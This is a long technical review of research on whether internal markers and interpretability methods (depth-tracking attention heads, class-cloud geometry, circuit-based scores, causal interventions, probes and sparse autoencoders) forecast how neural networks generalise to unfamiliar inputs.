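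Twelve one-layer networks followed neither rule on the test strings, and instead labelled a string true if its first bracket was an opening one. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar data. The lack of depth-tracking heads correctly predicted that these networks wouldn't follow the nesting rule, but not that they would use this shortcut.

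### Predicting a behaviour without causing it

Li and colleagues next tested whether the networks needed these attention patterns. They made every head attend equally to all the positions available to it, which removed the patterns and left the rest of the network unchanged. Nesting accuracy fell in networks whose heads consistently picked out negative depths on the test strings, but rose in networks with heads that were sign-matching on those strings, even though both kinds of head were associated with the nesting rule about equally strongly.

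A head can be a sign that a network will follow a rule even if the head itself makes the network follow that rule less often. Suppose, using invented figures, that some networks contain a part that checks nesting and would correctly reject 90% of the test strings on its own. The training that produces this part also tends to produce a sign-matching head, which interferes with the answer, so these networks reject only 80%. Other networks have neither part and reject 10%. Someone who sees the head can correctly forecast that the network will mostly follow the nesting rule, even though removing the head would raise its accuracy from 80% to 90%.

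Changing all the heads at once can't show which one was responsible, but changing one head at a time produced the same pattern with smaller effects. The difference between the two kinds of head appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When they classified heads by behaviour on familiar strings instead, removing attention patterns tended to lower nesting accuracy for both kinds. An analyst without the test strings could therefore have predicted the rule, but not which networks would improve without their attention patterns.

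The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.5% on average. Across the networks, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may have backup routes that work on familiar data but become unreliable on new inputs. If so, when a network still works on familiar data without some component, that is weak evidence that the component won't matter on other inputs.

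A marker that doesn't cause a behaviour can still help forecast it, but only while training keeps producing the two together. In the invented example, a different training method might produce the head without the part that checks nesting, and a forecast based on the head would then be wrong. This is a practical reason for Joshi and colleagues' demand that researchers explain when a proxy should keep working.

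### The shape of each class inside an image network

Depth-tracking heads are specific to brackets. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) looks for a more general marker in image classifiers. The paper compares its approach to medicine's use of cholesterol, which was linked to heart disease before anyone had worked out the biology.

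They used the activations in the layer just before the output. If this layer has 512 activations, each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the photographs of one class form a cloud of points. The researchers measured how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds after a random projection into fewer dimensions. The smallest number of dimensions that still gives at least a 50% chance of separating them is

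N = P·D / (Ψ·(1 + 1/R²)),

where P is the number of classes and the other terms describe the clouds:

- The *effective dimension* D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud spreads out, with more weight on the points that matter for separating it from other clouds.
- The *effective radius* R is the size of that spread relative to the distance of the cloud's centre from the origin.
- The *effective utility* Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It is low when the network has squeezed the variation out of a class without making the classes easier to separate.

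For example, two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9 need 2 × 10/(0.9 × 2), or about 11 dimensions. Reducing D to 8 lowers this to about 9, so a lower effective dimension makes the familiar classes easier to separate. But Chou and colleagues found that a lower effective dimension predicted worse performance on new classes. They attribute this to the network becoming too specialised. For instance, a network that only has to tell dogs from cats can discard the length of a dog's coat, but someone who later uses its activations to distinguish breeds may need that information.

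The researchers trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, varying the optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and random seed. All networks had training accuracy above 99% and test accuracy between 88% and 95%. To test a network on new classes, the researchers kept its weights fixed and trained a new linear classifier on its activations, using labelled pictures from CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 did better in this test. CIFAR-10 accuracy predicted performance on the new classes only weakly and inconsistently.

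Unlike the forecast for brackets, the marker predicts how useful a network's activations will be to someone who has labelled examples of the new classes. It doesn't predict what the original classifier will output for a new image.

### Choosing between two versions of an ImageNet model

Chou and colleagues then tried the marker on 20 public architectures trained on ImageNet. Each had an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers predicted which set would do better on new classes only when one set was clearly higher in both effective dimension and utility. They made predictions for 14 architectures and checked them on nine datasets, including images of flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

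The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. The results varied considerably between architectures:

| Architecture | Effective dimension (older, newer) | Utility (older, newer) | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 400MF | 10.98, 9.16 | 0.933, 0.914 | 8 of 9 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 9.19, 10.59 | 0.914, 0.925 | 8 of 9 |
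| ViT-L/16 | 9.56, 6.49 | 0.947, 0.888 | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89, 8.32 | 0.946, 0.907 | 1 of 9 |

The worst result was for ViT-H/14, a very large vision transformer. Both measures favoured its older weights, but the newer ones did better on seven datasets and tied on another. On photographs of plant and animal species, for example, the newer weights were right 70% of the time and the older ones 60%. The two sets also differ in an unusual way for this architecture. The older set adds a linear classifier to a pretrained network, while the newer one comes from training the whole network further on ImageNet.

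The gap between 73% and 37% exaggerates how much the markers contribute. In the published results, choosing the older weights every time would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, or 67%. The markers were right in seven more, and that lead comes entirely from Wide ResNet-50, the only architecture for which they favoured the newer weights. Nobody would have known in advance to prefer the older weights, so the markers did provide useful information. But their 92 correct predictions are mostly the result of detecting one widespread difference between two generations of training methods, rather than separate successes.

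Other measures of the clouds did about as well, with accuracies between 62% and 76%. One of them, the *participation ratio*, is much simpler. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a cloud along its main directions, the ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 10 for a cloud with equal variance in ten directions, and about 1.2 for a cloud with only two directions and 90% of the variance in one of them. Chou and colleagues claim only that measures of this kind predict transfer better than ImageNet accuracy does, not that effective dimension and utility are the best pair of markers.

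The markers did not work for every kind of shift. The researchers also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of the same ten classes, using the networks' original outputs. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on these pictures, although it sometimes failed too. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the new environment will bring new classes or corrupted pictures before choosing a measure.

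### Which connections a network relies on

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, built markers from the connections between a network's components. They studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use attention heads to combine information from them. Papernotes' *Inside-Out*, a summary of the work, gives the formulas. The weight of a connection e is the average change in the network's output when the researchers remove it:

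c(e) = average over images x of KL(output without e, full output).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. To remove a connection, the researchers replace the signal passing through it with its average over the data. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimate the weights from gradients. The calculation compares the network only with itself, so it needs images but no labels.

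*Dependency Depth Bias* is for choosing between models before use. It compares the weights of connections in deep layers, near the output, with those in shallow layers, near the input:

Dependency Depth Bias = log(total deep weight / total shallow weight).

Totals of 6 and 2 give log 3, or about 1.1, while totals of 2 and 6 give about −1.1. A higher value should indicate better generalisation, on the theory that deep layers represent the content of an image while shallow layers respond to details such as texture, which may change between environments. The version that did best on average uses only connections leading directly to the output.

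*Circuit Shift Score* is for monitoring one model after it goes into use. The researchers calculate the connection weights on familiar images and again on new ones, then measure how much the weights differ. The most successful version compares the two rankings of the connections using *Spearman's rank correlation*, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If four connections change from the order 1, 2, 3, 4 to 2, 1, 3, 4, the correlation is 0.8. The more the order changes, the larger the expected loss of accuracy.

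### How well the connection markers worked

Peng and colleagues tested Dependency Depth Bias on three collections:

- PACS, which shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches
- Camelyon17, which contains tissue slides from different hospitals
- Terra Incognita, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras in different places.

Each marker's score is the average of three measures of how closely it agreed with accuracy in the new environment. Dependency Depth Bias scored 0.766, while the best existing marker overall, in-distribution accuracy, scored 0.632.

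Dependency Depth Bias has a much smaller advantage over in-distribution accuracy for choosing between models. Kendall's rank correlation, one of the three measures, is based on how often a marker puts two networks in the right order. On PACS it was 0.731 for Dependency Depth Bias and 0.720 for in-distribution accuracy. If there are no ties, the two methods order about 87% and 86% of pairs correctly. Most of the improvement on PACS was in how closely the results followed a straight line, which matters for estimating a network's accuracy but not for picking the best network.

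The in-distribution accuracy of these networks also varied widely. The supplement to *Inside-Out* reports averages on PACS ranging from 48% for networks trained from scratch to 97% for networks pretrained on a large version of ImageNet. A marker can do well in such a set just by separating strong networks from weak ones. The test therefore doesn't show how well Dependency Depth Bias would distinguish networks with the same in-distribution accuracy, which is when an analyst most needs a marker.

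The results for monitoring were stronger. Circuit Shift Score averaged 0.811 across four collections, compared with 0.470 for the best existing method, the estimator from Garg and colleagues. The largest differences were on PACS and Camelyon17. On Camelyon17's hospital slides, the new score's rank correlation with accuracy was 0.807, compared with 0.273 for the best existing measure. On ImageNet, the new score was hardly better than the estimator (0.961 against 0.957).

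The researchers use artificially corrupted images with known labels to choose the shift score that triggers an alarm, because the score alone doesn't show whether accuracy has become unacceptable. They find the kind of corruption that brings accuracy closest to the lowest acceptable value and use its shift score as the threshold. This works only if a given score corresponds to about the same drop in accuracy under real shifts as under artificial ones.

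### What each marker requires

These markers suit different situations, depending on what data the analyst has:

| Marker | Data needed for a forecast | Shifts tested | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-tracking heads (Li and colleagues) | Familiar strings | Strings on which two known rules disagree | Which rule a network will follow |
| Effective dimension and utility (Chou and colleagues) | Familiar images with class labels | New classes | Which network's activations will be more useful |
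| Dependency Depth Bias (Peng and colleagues) | Unlabelled new images | New styles, hospitals and places | Which network will be more accurate |
| Circuit Shift Score (Peng and colleagues) | Familiar images and unlabelled new ones | New styles, hospitals, regions and years, and corrupted images | How much accuracy one network will lose |

Only the first two can give a forecast before new inputs are available. The attention heads give the most specific forecast, because we can work out the network's answer to a particular string from the rule. But the researchers could define these heads only because they already knew nesting was one of the possible rules. With a network trained on real photographs, an analyst usually has no such list of rules. The other markers don't need one, but they don't show which images a network will get wrong.

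### Whether a marker works on other networks

A marker found in one set of networks may not work in another. The markers found in CIFAR-10 networks also worked for most ImageNet architectures, but not for the two largest vision transformers. The relation between a marker and generalisation can even reverse. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high effective dimension and generalise badly. They also cite earlier work in which a low dimension in the final layers went with better accuracy on familiar classes. A high dimension is therefore a good sign only when comparing trained networks with similar accuracy for use on new classes.

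Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested both of Peng and colleagues' markers on two larger collections. Office-Home has 65 classes in four styles, and DomainNet has 345 classes in six. The table shows rank correlations with accuracy in the new environment:

| Marker | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency Depth Bias | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
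| Circuit Shift Score | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy on held-back familiar data | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

On DomainNet, Dependency Depth Bias was hardly better than ordinary test accuracy. The comparison is rough because the first three rows cover only the vision transformers, 12 of the study's 48 networks. Banerjee and colleagues are also promoting their own marker, the Circuit Alignment Score in the third row. Still, the drop in correlation from 0.89 to 0.63 on a harder collection is a reason to retest a marker before relying on it in a new setting.

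The Circuit Alignment Score needs no images from the new environment. For each class, the researchers find the connections that a network uses in each of several training environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. They then calculate

average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes.

If a network uses similar connections for dogs in every style (a similarity of 0.8) and different ones for dogs and horses (0.3), its score is the difference between the two, 0.5. With only one training environment, there are no styles to compare, and the rank correlation drops to between 0.39 and 0.52. Banerjee and colleagues prove that the ranking of networks becomes correct as the number of environments grows, but the proof assumes that networks with higher accuracy in new environments also have higher scores. They checked this assumption only by experiment,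 so the theorem can't guarantee a correct ranking for a new kind of network.

Some evidence also counts against the theory behind Dependency Depth Bias. *Layer by layer, module by module* compares linear classifiers trained on different layers of pretrained vision transformers, and finds that deeper layers give worse results mainly because the new data differs from the pretraining data. This doesn't contradict the correlations that Peng and colleagues found, because they measured how much a network uses its deep layers, not how useful those layers are to a new classifier. But it does mean that reliance on deep layers isn't always a sign of robustness.

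Researchers have proposed similar markers for language. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, measure how consistently a network's activations respond when one part of a sentence or command changes. This consistency had a 0.94 correlation with accuracy on new combinations of familiar parts. They tested only four transformer designs, so the measure may partly reflect differences between designs rather than between individual networks. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, instead asks whether a language model applies the same internal process consistently.

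A marker's value for one network may mean little without similar networks for comparison. In Chou and colleagues' ImageNet results, the older MobileNet weights had the highest effective dimension, at 13.1, while the older ViT-B/16 weights had only 9.6. Yet ViT-B/16 did far better on new classes, with 94% accuracy on photographs of food, compared with 73% for MobileNet. The researchers therefore use the marker only to choose between sets of weights for the same architecture.

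## Does knowing a network's mechanism predict its answers on unfamiliar inputs?

Depth-tracking heads and geometric markers can help forecast which networks will generalise, but they don't explain how any one network arrives at its answers. Knowing the steps a network follows would be more useful, because someone could apply them to a new input and work out the network's answer without needing similar networks for comparison. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to recover those steps.

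### Probes, interventions and circuits

Suppose a small network answers questions such as "Does an item that costs 5 fall between 3 and 8?" Three of its activations are A, B and C. A is 1 if the price is above the lower bound and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the price is below the upper bound and 0 otherwise. C is the price itself. The network answers yes if A and B are both 1.

| Range | Price | A | B | C | Answer |
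|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 3 to 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | No |
| 3 to 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | No |

A *probe* is a simple model that estimates a quantity from a network's activations. It is usually linear, meaning that its estimate is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Here, a probe can recover the price perfectly by giving C a weight of 1 and the other activations a weight of 0. This proves that the network contains the price, but not that the network's answer depends on C.

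In an *intervention*, we change an activation to see whether the output changes. If we run the network on the first question but replace B with its value from the second, the answer changes from yes to no. If we replace C instead, the answer stays the same, so the network doesn't use C. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) compares this to debugging, where a programmer pauses a program at the same point on two inputs, copies a variable's value from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue.

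A *circuit* is a minimal part of a network that carries out a particular task. In this example, it consists of A, B, the comparisons that produce them and the final step, but not C.

A simplified description of a network is *faithful* on a set of inputs if it behaves as the full network does on them. Suppose every item in the training questions costs more than the lower bound. A is then always 1, so the description "answer yes if B is 1" is faithful on those questions. But on the unfamiliar question about the item that costs 2, the description gives yes and the network correctly gives no.

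Real networks usually spread a quantity over many activations, so researchers look for *directions* (weighted combinations of activations) that behave as A or B does here.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues showed in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024) that this kind of failure happens with trained networks and standard methods. They trained small transformers on strings containing 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open and match its type. After `([]{`, for example, the only possible closing bracket is `}`.

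The networks seemed to use a method that a person might write. The first layer worked out the depth at each position, and the second used the depth to attend to the right opening bracket. The current position has a list of numbers called a *query*, and each position it can attend to has a list called a *key*. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives.

To simplify the second layer, the researchers collected its queries and keys for 1,000 training strings. They used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which these varied most, and discarded the other directions. They then ran the network with the simplified queries and keys to compare its predictions with the original network's.

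With as few as four directions, the simplified network agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions for familiar bracket structures, meaning sequences of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training with other bracket types. On unfamiliar structures, the simplified network often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. Anyone relying on the simplified network would have predicted mistakes that the original didn't make. Clustering the queries and keys and replacing each with the centre of its cluster caused the same problem.

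Another simplification, *one-hot attention*, had the opposite effect. It gives all of a position's attention to the single best match. It was faithful to the original network on familiar and unfamiliar structures of ordinary depth, but not on more deeply nested strings. The original network was right about 75% of the time on those strings, and the simplified network did slightly better. A researcher who had tested one-hot attention only on unfamiliar structures of ordinary depth would have had good reason to trust it, and would then have overestimated the original network's accuracy on deeper strings.

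The errors go in both directions because the simplifications remove different things. Keeping the strongest directions preserved coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but lost finer detail. Whether the depth is odd or even is enough to identify it in a string that never goes beyond depth 2, but does not distinguish depth 2 from depth 4 in a string that reaches depth 4. The original network still has the finer detail, so it can succeed where the simplified one fails.

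One-hot attention instead removes the influence of weaker matches. Suppose, using invented figures, that the network gives 40% of its attention to the correct opening bracket, which is round, and 20% to each of three square ones. The square brackets receive 60% in total, so the network may predict a square closing bracket. With one-hot attention, the round bracket receives 100% and the prediction is correct. Friedman and colleagues found errors of this kind on deeper strings, where the correct bracket received the most attention but too much went to others.

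The researchers repeated the experiment with larger networks trained to predict the next character in Java functions. This time they simplified one attention head at a time and looked only at characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified and original networks agreed more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. Agreement did not clearly differ on more deeply nested Java. The researchers suggest that in code written by people, other parts of the text also help to predict a bracket's type.

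The gap between languages was larger for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function, which require the network to find one particular place in the text. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, perhaps because nearby text is usually enough to predict them. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head seems to be an *induction head*, which helps a network copy text by finding what came next the last time a similar passage occurred.

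Using more varied data to choose the simplification might help, but Friedman and colleagues warn that a feature can matter on new inputs and still vary too little for the simplification to preserve it. They simplified only one component at a time, and suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found with one variant of a task may not be faithful on another, and that a single faithful circuit can combine two distinct mechanisms. In the price network, a search that used only items costing more than the lower bound could leave A out of the circuit, because A would never change. A search that used only items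 costing less than the upper bound could leave out B.

### Checking for a known mechanism on each new input

A mechanism found on familiar inputs may not operate on unfamiliar ones. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) test whether the mechanism is operating on each new input and use the result to predict whether the model's answer is correct. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model Meta released in 2024.

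One of their tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price falls within a range. Llama answered 96% of ordinary prompts correctly. Its accuracy fell to 91% when the researchers changed the currency format, for example by replacing dollar signs with lira signs, and to 80% when they added typing errors. To predict which answers were wrong, they used a method called *counterfactual simulation*:

1. Start with a mechanism that earlier research has identified. For PriceTag, the model has to compare the price with the bounds and combine the results.
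2. Find the directions that hold an intermediate result, such as whether the price is below the upper bound. A search adjusts the directions until copying their values between prompts changes the model's answers as the mechanism implies.
3. Run the model on the new prompt and record the values along those directions.
4. Take several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly, and run each one again with the recorded values copied in.
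5. Work out from the mechanism what each answer should now be, and count how often the model gives it.

If R is a matrix whose columns are the chosen directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the copying step is

h_changed = h_familiar + R·Rᵀ·(h_new − h_familiar),

where h stands for the activations at the chosen place in the model. This replaces the part of h that lies along the chosen directions and leaves the rest alone. The score for the new prompt is

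score = (runs that give the expected answer) / (all runs).

For example, suppose we ask the model whether a price of 10 lira is between 3 and 8 lira. The model should record that the price is not below the upper bound. Copying this result into a familiar prompt about an item that costs 5 should change the answer from yes to no. If the answer changes as expected in nine runs out of ten, the score is 0.9 and the model's answer to the lira prompt is probably right. If it does so in only five, the model may not have made the comparison properly, so its answer to the lira prompt is suspect.

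Huang and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with two shifts for each. They used AUC to measure how well each method ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten shifts, and its average AUC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table compares it with two of those earlier methods: the model's confidence (the probability it assigns to its own answer) and a probe on the last word or symbol of the prompt. The table includes one shift from each task and uses the best version of the confidence score.

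| Task and shift | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Choosing a name to complete a sentence, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
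| Following an instruction about Harry Potter, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

On familiar PriceTag prompts, the probe had an AUC of 0.955. Changing the currency format reduced this to 0.627, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The probe had learned something that correlated with correct answers on the original prompts but only weakly on the new ones. Testing it only on familiar prompts would not have revealed this.

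Counterfactual simulation requires someone to know the mechanism already. Its advantage in the table is largest for the first two tasks, whose mechanisms earlier researchers had worked out in detail. For the exam questions, which range from abstract algebra to international law, Huang and colleagues could use only a general mechanism for answering multiple-choice questions.

The method also must run the model on each new input, so it can help monitor a model in use but can't forecast performance before any inputs are available. These tests changed only details that should not affect the answer. If a shop began to include tax in the upper bound, the model could apply the old mechanism perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

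Campos and colleagues tested the approach on a harder problem. They had two language models judge whether computer programs were correct, and tried to predict which judgements to trust. When the programs were in a different programming language from the training examples, a probe on the directions found by intervention was the best predictor for Qwen3-Coder-30B. Its AUC was on average 0.09 higher than that of the model's confidence and 0.04 higher than that of the best method that didn't use interventions. No method stood out for gpt-oss-20b. When the programs came from a different collection of programming problems, no method was reliable.

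The improvement for Qwen came from choosing the right directions, not from repeating the intervention on every new program. Interventions may therefore be most useful for deciding which activations a probe should read. The probe can then read them on each new input with little extra computation.

### Information that a network stores but does not use

In the price network, C contains the price but has no effect on the answer. *The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) reports the same situation in networks that predict how physical systems change. One network predicted the next state of a pendulum from its current state. A linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy from the activations with an R² of 1.00, which means it explained all the variation in energy. This result does not show that the network used energy to make its predictions.

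To check, Liao and Cao took the direction that the probe had found and replaced the network's value along it with the value from another state of the pendulum. They then calculated

τ = correlation(change in output, difference in energy between the two states).

A τ near 1 means that the output follows the energy, and a τ near 0 means that it doesn't. For the pendulum network, τ was −0.01. The network didn't need the energy, because the current state is enough to determine the next one. The researchers then used the same activations to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which does depend on its energy, and this time τ was 0.97.

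They found a similar pattern in Poseidon-B, a network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained to predict fluid flow. A probe recovered kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92, but replacing it had almost no effect on the network's own predictions (τ = 0.06).

Liao and Cao then studied 12 models on a task with a shortcut that stopped working out of distribution. A probe recovered the quantity the models should have used with an R² of 1.00 in every case. Six models nevertheless failed on the new inputs, with an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six had an accuracy of 1.00. What distinguished them was the *deployment gap*:

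deployment gap = τ for an output that needs the quantity − τ for the model's own prediction.

The gap was about −0.13 for the models that failed and 0.66 for the others. Across the 12 models, the gap's correlation with out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.97.

This is strong evidence that a successful probe can't show whether a model will generalise, but weaker evidence that the deployment gap can forecast this. The sample was only twelve models, which fell into two distinct groups. Any measure that cleanly separates two tight groups will have a correlation near 1 with accuracy, so the result doesn't show that the gap can rank models with intermediate accuracy.

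It is also unclear how to interpret the gap for a new model. Liao and Cao take the pendulum network's gap of 0.97 − (−0.01) = 0.98 to mean that it stores energy without using it, but for the 12 models they take a large gap to mean that a model does use the quantity. Networks also often store the same information along several directions, so replacing it along only one can make a quantity seem less important than it is.

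### Blinding an agent to obstacles

One way to test an explanation of a network is to predict what a change to the network will do, then make the change. Hilton and colleagues (2020) did this early on in *Understanding RL Vision*, with a network trained to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player, or *agent*, has to avoid buzzsaws and moving enemies and collect a coin at the end of the level. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

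The researchers grouped the activations in one layer into features and used heat maps to see what each one responded to, such as buzzsaws, enemies or coins. They then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to buzzsaws. If they had understood the buzzsaw feature correctly, the agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as well as before. They did the same for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed because of each obstacle.

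| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original agent, with buzzsaws invisible in the game | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The predictions were right about which failures would increase. Collisions with enemies moving right may have increased because enemies can change direction. But the explanation was incomplete. An agent that couldn't detect buzzsaws should have failed about as often as the original agent did when they were invisible. The edited agent failed far less often, so the network must have had other ways to detect them. Further editing never made the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without also harming its other abilities.

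The predictions in this experiment were about changes to the network, not about a new environment. The same features might not have shown what the agent would do if the coin were somewhere else. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent heading for the coin would look the same as one heading for the end. Later experiments showed that an agent trained on a version of CoinRun could learn simply to move right.

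Hilton and colleagues also found that agents with more interpretable features generalised better. When they trained agents on only 100 levels, the agents completed about 63% of new levels, and two researchers rated an average of 20% of the features as interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, these figures rose to about 99% and 84%. The ratings were subjective, and the raters could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had trained on, so Hilton and colleagues treat the comparison as illustrative.

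### Sparse autoencoder features in new settings

To train a probe, someone first has to choose what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find meaningful directions without being told. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe it as approximating a network's activations x by a sum of features,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f_F(x)·d_F.

Each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is zero or a positive number that shows how active the feature is. Training reduces

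‖x − approximation‖² + λ·(f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + … + f_F(x)·‖d_F‖).

The first term penalises a poor approximation, and the second penalises activity, so only a few features are active at once. λ sets the balance between them. Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each piece of text. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder had learned only from text.

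That example suggests that a feature can keep its meaning in a new setting. But Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to tell whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that this is hard because there is no list of true features to compare them with. Researchers have therefore tested whether features found on one set of inputs still work on another.

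Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in Google's Gemma 2 model that show whether a question is answerable from the information provided. The best features identified answerable questions about 80% of the time on the original dataset, and linear probes did so about 90% of the time. Results on other datasets varied widely. Several features and the probe did well on equations with missing values. Some features did reasonably well on questions about celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The autoencoder contained good features for the other datasets, but the search on the original data had not selected them.

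In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results that changed their team's research plans. They wanted to detect prompts with harmful intent, even when the user had added a *jailbreak*, text designed to get round a model's refusals. The out-of-distribution test used different jailbreaks from the training data. The researchers expected a detector based on a few meaningful features to avoid spurious cues and so generalise better than an ordinary probe.

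The ordinary linear probe generalized better instead, with an AUC of about 0.999 on the new data. Detectors that used about 20 autoencoder features worked well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Even a probe using the autoencoder's whole approximation of the activations did worse than one using the activations themselves, by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on the new data. This suggests that the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered more after the shift. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap between the single-feature detectors and the ordinary probe.

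The team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but still considered them useful tools. The autoencoders had already helped to clean the data for this experiment. One feature separated harmless from harmful prompts because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. Removing such cues probably also helped the linear probe to generalise. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found spurious cues about as well with simpler methods.

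### Why probes sometimes stop working

Probes can fail under shift, despite the success of the linear probe at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes did poorly on long prompts and on conversations with several turns. In *Legible Failures* (2026), by contrast, a probe used without refitting detected when language models mixed up information in their prompts. It did better than the models' own confidence on all six models tested, whether the researchers changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of competing information. With two changes at once, it did better on five of the six.

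A probe can fail even if the activations still contain the information it needs. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studied probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. Probes could work well on each dataset when trained on that same dataset, but a probe trained on one often did badly on another, especially when the answers were long. The activations still contained information about correctness after the shift, but the relationship between activations and correctness had changed.

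Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, explain how novel combinations can cause this kind of failure. A network can represent more concepts than it has activations, an arrangement called *superposition*. For example, suppose it represents three concepts with two activations:

- concept 1 adds (1, 0)
- concept 2 adds (0, 1)
- concept 3 adds (−0.8, −0.6).

In training, concept 2 always occurs with either concept 1 or concept 3. The activations are (1, 1) with concept 1 and (−0.8, 0.4) with concept 3, so a probe that classifies concept 1 as present whenever the first activation is above 0.5 is always right on the training inputs. If concepts 1 and 3 occur together for the first time, the activations are (0.2, −0.6), and the probe misses concept 1 although the network represents it exactly as before.

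Someone who knew all three directions could still get the right answer. If each concept can only be present in a positive amount, and no more than two can be present at once, then only concepts 1 and 3 together can produce (0.2, −0.6). Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether concepts can be recovered this way in simulations where the true concepts were known. Given the true directions, a method that solved for the concepts separately on each input recovered them almost perfectly in novel combinations. Sparse autoencoders did not, mainly because they had learned the wrong directions. Solving for the concepts on each input with those learned directions still gave worse results than using the true ones. An older way of learning directions also failed when the number of concepts was large.

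## Does inspection predict more than outputs and test scores do?

Inspection takes time and skill, so it is worth doing only if it improves on forecasts from information that is easier to get. The easiest to get is the model's score on held-back data, followed by its outputs on new inputs, which need no labels. For many shifts in the input data, these two sources predict accuracy very well.

### Reading new accuracy off a line

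In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to deep networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar test images against its accuracy on images from a new source. For many of the new sources, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

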